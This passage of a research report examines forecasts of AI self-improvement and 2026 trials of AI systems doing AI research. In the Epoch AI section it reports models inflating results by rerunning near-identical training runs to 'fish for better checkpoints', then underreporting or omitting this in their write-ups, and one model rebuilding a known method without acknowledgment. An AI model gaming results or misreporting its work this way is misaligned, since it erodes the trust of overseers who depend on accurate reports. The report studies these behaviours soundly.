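Tadepalli varied all the inputs within their ranges, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them. Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out computation for experiments, which makes acceleration look easier than it may be. It also leaves out AI systems with better research taste than any person, which could make acceleration easier.

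Models of the wider economy are just as sensitive to slow components. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for explosive growth at only 13% of tasks automated, assuming that the tasks only people can do don't hold back the rest. If they did, growth would gradually slow unless AI systems took over new tasks quickly enough to compensate.

### What the engineering record adds

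The comparisons of wings, muscles and eyes can't be used to estimate *r*, because they measure how well designs performed but not how much research went into them. Chess is an exception. The Stockfish data run from 2013 to 2024, after machines had overtaken people, so they cover the stage that matters most for automated research. Erdil and colleagues estimated a β of 0.476 and a λ of 0.392. If chess programs had done their own research, with research input growing in proportion to their efficiency, each doubling of efficiency would have taken 2^(0.476 − 0.392), or about 1.06, times as long as the last.

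This is a single case. Its measure of effort was the number of tests, so it describes the returns to experiments rather than to ideas. The data also contain a large jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions, and a smooth growth equation can't predict when such an idea will arrive.

The record provides clearer evidence about slow components. A forecaster who combined muscles and batteries into one score would have wrongly expected Harvard's robot insects to fly on their own, and one who rated running robots by their best parts would have wrongly expected them to beat animals. If AI research works the same way, how fast AI systems write code is a poor guide to how fast research as a whole will go.

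Engineers have often got around a slow component by changing the task, as they did when they paved roads for wheels. AI laboratories may find similar workarounds, such as small experiments that reliably predict the results of large ones. The history of engineering doesn't show whether such workarounds exist in AI research, but forecasters should look for them before treating any bottleneck as permanent.

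The record also helps estimate how far AI could improve before reaching its effective limits. Suppose that engineers can surpass the brain's learning by a factor of 100 at most, in line with their gains in other domains, and that the first automated researchers start four orders of magnitude behind the brain. The limits would then be six orders of magnitude above the starting point, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. With an initial *r* of 1.2, acceleration would end after a sixth of that distance, or one order of magnitude. Erdil and Barnett expected a software explosion to go about that far, although they did not rely on comparisons with evolution.

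The AI Futures Project already uses similar evidence to estimate how quickly AI systems will gain research taste. Its forecasters looked at how quickly AI had crossed the human range on other measures. Those crossings took very different amounts of time, so the estimate depends on which abilities resemble research taste.

More historical comparisons are unlikely to settle these disputes, because researchers, chips and data grew together in the past. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that would separate their effects. For example, a laboratory could give randomly chosen researchers different amounts of computation and compare their progress.

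## Trials of AI systems doing AI research

Forecasters have mostly relied on expert judgment to estimate how well AI systems can choose experiments and interpret results. In 2026 several groups gave AI systems real research problems and compared the systems' work with people's. The systems did well at some kinds of research and badly at others.

### Feedback in each part of AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* is modeled on the US government's database of occupations. It divides the work of an AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates how far current AI systems automate each task, from 0 to 5. The table below divides the work into five broader parts and gives rough estimates of how soon researchers find out whether they did well and how clear the answer is.

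| Part of the work | Time to feedback | Clarity of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Seconds to hours | High, if there are good tests |
| Small experiments | Minutes to days | High, apart from random variation |
| Large training runs | Weeks to months | High for the whole system, low for each change |
| Judging results | Days to years | Low, because experts often disagree |
| Choosing questions | Months to years | Very low |

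A laboratory may change dozens of things between one large training run and the next, and it can't afford to repeat the run without each change to find out which ones helped. Choices of research question are even harder to evaluate, because researchers rarely learn what they would have discovered by working on something else.

If good feedback explains why engineers caught up quickly in chess and ammonia, AI systems should do best at the parts of AI research near the top of the table. The researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected roughly this. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

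In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* that most people he met at the leading laboratories programmed entirely through AI systems, and increasingly had them write the tests and check the code as well.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Where a computer can score the results, developers can combine a language model with an evolutionary search. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It works as follows:

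1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes a second program that scores the results.
2. The system picks one program from its database of earlier attempts, along with a few others for inspiration, and shows them to a language model.
3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system runs the new program and scores it.
5. If the new program is promising, the system adds it to the database. It then returns to step 2.

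AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, where a famous method from 1969 needs 49. Programmers can multiply larger matrices by applying such a method repeatedly. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, they would apply it five times and need (48/49)⁵, or about 90%, as many multiplications as with the 1969 method. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

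One of its results made an important routine in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1%, because most of that time went to other things.

Like natural selection, the method can keep a change that works even if nobody understands why, and its varied population helps it avoid dead ends. It most resembles the directed evolution of enzymes, except that a language model proposes the changes. Because the model draws on what people have written about programming, its proposals are much better than random mutations and can change several interdependent parts at once.

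Developers have since applied similar loops to AI research, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes several. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) and has them modify their own code. It uses their scores on programming tests to decide which agents to keep. In its original trial, the score on one test of fixing real software rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the gain came from better tools and instructions.

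In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and checks whether the model improves. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the successful edits included adjusting constants and changing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Karpathy considered the improvements real but not groundbreaking. A gain from a new seed may be luck, so a system that keeps such gains can count random variation as progress.

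*MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a self-evolving system for discovering machine learning algorithms. It attributes the difficulties of existing agents on long problems to separate branches of the search not sharing what they learn, a lack of memory of past attempts, and the absence of a higher level of control. Better memory could make such a search less wasteful, but someone still has to supply a way of scoring the results.

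### Choosing experiments

Most tests of how well AI systems do research measure programming and the choice of experiments together. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. The model under test acts as a researcher who can only describe experiments in words. A second AI system, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The researcher then chooses the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

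The eight tasks cover topics such as selecting training data, training language models and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each has a numerical score. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that developers can't train models on them.

They recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, who worked under the same limits and with the same coding system. At least two people attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt. Their main measure is

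compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed

where both needed to reach the same score, the final score of whichever did worse. If an expert took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.84, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest at 2.3, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. On these tasks, Opus 5.5 therefore made better use of chips than the experts did. It also cost less in total, at an average of $282 per attempt compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

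The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores, which don't account for how much chip time the models used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

Diminishing returns could explain the difference. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of the final score in 20 hours and spends another 20 on the last 5%. A model that works for 40 hours has a multiplier of 0.5 if it reaches 95% and 1 if it reaches 100%, so a slightly better result doubles its measured efficiency. A laboratory short of chips would value that efficiency, but one that needs a result nobody has achieved would care more about the final score.

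Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most tuned a known recipe or combined published methods. None contained an invented component, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The human experts didn't invent anything in their final submissions either, so the trial doesn't show whether people are better inventors than the models. Either 40 hours of chip time was too little for invention, or combining known methods worked well enough without it.

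People were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at recognizing chance results. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Extra thinking may partly make up for a shortage of chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and its total cost by 53%. The interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain may be due to chance.

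Automated researchers have also beaten people at some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip, and public tests measured the results. The best automated methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, and also worked on a test the agents had not used. Starting from human ideas did not improve the agents' results. But the researchers had at most eight hours each, which is very little time to develop a new training method.

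With its clear goal and many cheap tests, this kind of work resembles BASF's search for an ammonia catalyst.

### Whole research projects

AI systems have done much worse when they had to find and develop an original idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI trial in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a technique that worked as well as a recent human method they had never seen. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), improves a language model after its main training by having it learn from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

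GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous count, but it made training slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. The part of the method that worked seems to have come from methods GPT-5.6 Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. The best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average by chance. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. People therefore had to check every result, which used some of the time automation was supposed to save.

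Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably encountered the SDPO paper during training. Astra got the highest score among the models by partly rebuilding the method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several unsuccessful experiments. Neither did as well as the original researchers, even though both seemed to know the answer, so a shortage of ideas wasn't the only problem. This is only one invention, though, and the models might have found another more easily.

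Kirgis and colleagues tested a broader kind of research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables no longer resembles the data it was designed for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, further credit for renting chips, and internet access. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference, which researchers from the original study then reviewed.

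The authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, clearly rejecting both. But they found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and fixed most technical faults without help. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

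The agents mostly failed because of poor decisions. The one studying personalities planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected all its early ideas within 14 hours based on weak tests, then argued that no detector of the required kind could exist. It had more than 100 hours left before its deadline but never started again with a new approach. Both agents left over half of their language model budget unspent.

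Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. Unlike the earlier agent, this one spent its money too quickly, using all $3,000 in just over two days. Again, its experiments were too small and it made no original contribution.

The trial has weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approaches. The human researchers had spent months on their studies, while the agents had six days and had to submit a paper even if they found nothing useful. Some of the trial's leaders acknowledged that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But bias is unlikely to explain the outcome, because the agents' own AI reviewer also accepted none of their drafts in 15 rounds.

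Newer models still fall short of people at some real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

Epoch AI studies AI but does not build frontier systems, so these tasks are less direct evidence about work at an AI laboratory. The trial by Kirgis and colleagues provides more direct evidence about the integration explanation and fits it well, because the agents did many individual steps well but did the whole projects badly.

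### Judging results and choosing questions

Some trials test research judgment separately. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to predict which proposal in each pair expert researchers preferred. Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

Guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/92), or about 5 percentage points, over 92 pairs. Fable 5 scored less than two standard errors above chance, so the benchmark is only weak evidence that it can judge proposals better than a guesser. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which studies would succeed.

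In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the benchmark's creators doubted that training a model to do well on one hard-to-check research test would necessarily make it better at others. The creator thought models would already be much stronger if such gains carried over easily.

Hall and Myers (2026) found similar evidence in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, they compared models' research plans with a leading scholar's published work. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. This matches the table of feedback, because a reader can check a study's design for flaws long before anyone knows whether the question was worth asking.

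AI systems can also recognize a weakness in research without fixing it. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later criticized, such as examples the agent had hand-picked. But they listed the serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and making smaller claims.

If AI reviewers can reliably recognize good research, developers could use their judgments as feedback in training, much as they use the results of games to train chess programs. Kirgis and colleagues saw this possibility but couldn't test it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected every paper would have done equally well.

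### The dispute over open-ended work

These results have led to a dispute about how to interpret AI progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they don't assume that automating AI research will lead to superintelligence.

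*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies the distinction to forecasts of AI improving itself. Much of AI research doesn't have a score that an agent can steadily raise, although some people have concluded that self-improvement is near because agents can now make progress on research tasks that are easy to verify. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan took part in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, so the trial is not independent support for their essay's view.

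The main reply is that measured research ability is rising fast, so trials soon go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that abilities useful for AI research were growing rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Kirgis and colleagues ran their main trial on Opus 4.8, which had a multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal. Opus 5.5 had reached a multiplier of 2.3 by September 2026.

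Jaffe and Sherburn calculated what their trend would imply for the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's settings. The share of simulations in which better research taste alone makes progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend continues and also holds for research at the largest scale, and that AI systems get better at choosing questions as quickly as at choosing experiments.

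Another test in TasteVal gives evidence on whether the gap is widening. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks to hide the scores and the exact scoring method from the models. The table shows the compute multipliers of an older and a newer model.

| Model | Score visible | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the score cut both models' multipliers by half or slightly more. The newer model's multiplier was 8 times the older one's when the score was visible and about 9.5 times when it was hidden, so on these four tasks, hiding the score did not cut the newer model's multiplier by a larger fraction. If multipliers kept doubling every three months, halving them would delay progress by only about three months.

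This evidence is limited because four tasks are too few for precise results and neither drop was statistically significant. The tasks also remained fairly well defined. Each specified what to improve, and in nearly every attempt the models built their own tests to replace the hidden score. An agent that has to decide whether a research question is worth pursuing can't rely on such tests. So the critics may be right that a large gap exists, even if they are wrong that it is growing.

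### The limits of short, scored tasks

Someone who writes a scored task has already done some of the research. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours on average designing and implementing each of their tasks. They had to find a problem that mattered, decide what would count as progress and make sure a model couldn't get a high score by cheating. AlphaEvolve also depends on people to supply its scoring programs. A model's success on such a task doesn't show that it could have set up the problem itself.

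The experiments are also tiny compared with the ones laboratories care about most. In 40 hours, one H100 can perform about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. Bhatia estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took about seven million times as many. Researchers often find that a method that helps a small model does nothing for a large one, and none of these trials tested whether an AI system can tell in advance which improvements will carry over.

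METR had only ten business days of access to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR used this evidence to try to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, but that also depends on how much of the research consists of such tasks.

Longer trials inside the laboratories could answer some of these questions. A laboratory could record which ideas came from AI systems and which from people, then use the same budget to test both at increasing scales. The most useful figure would be the share of ideas from each source that still helped in the largest training runs.
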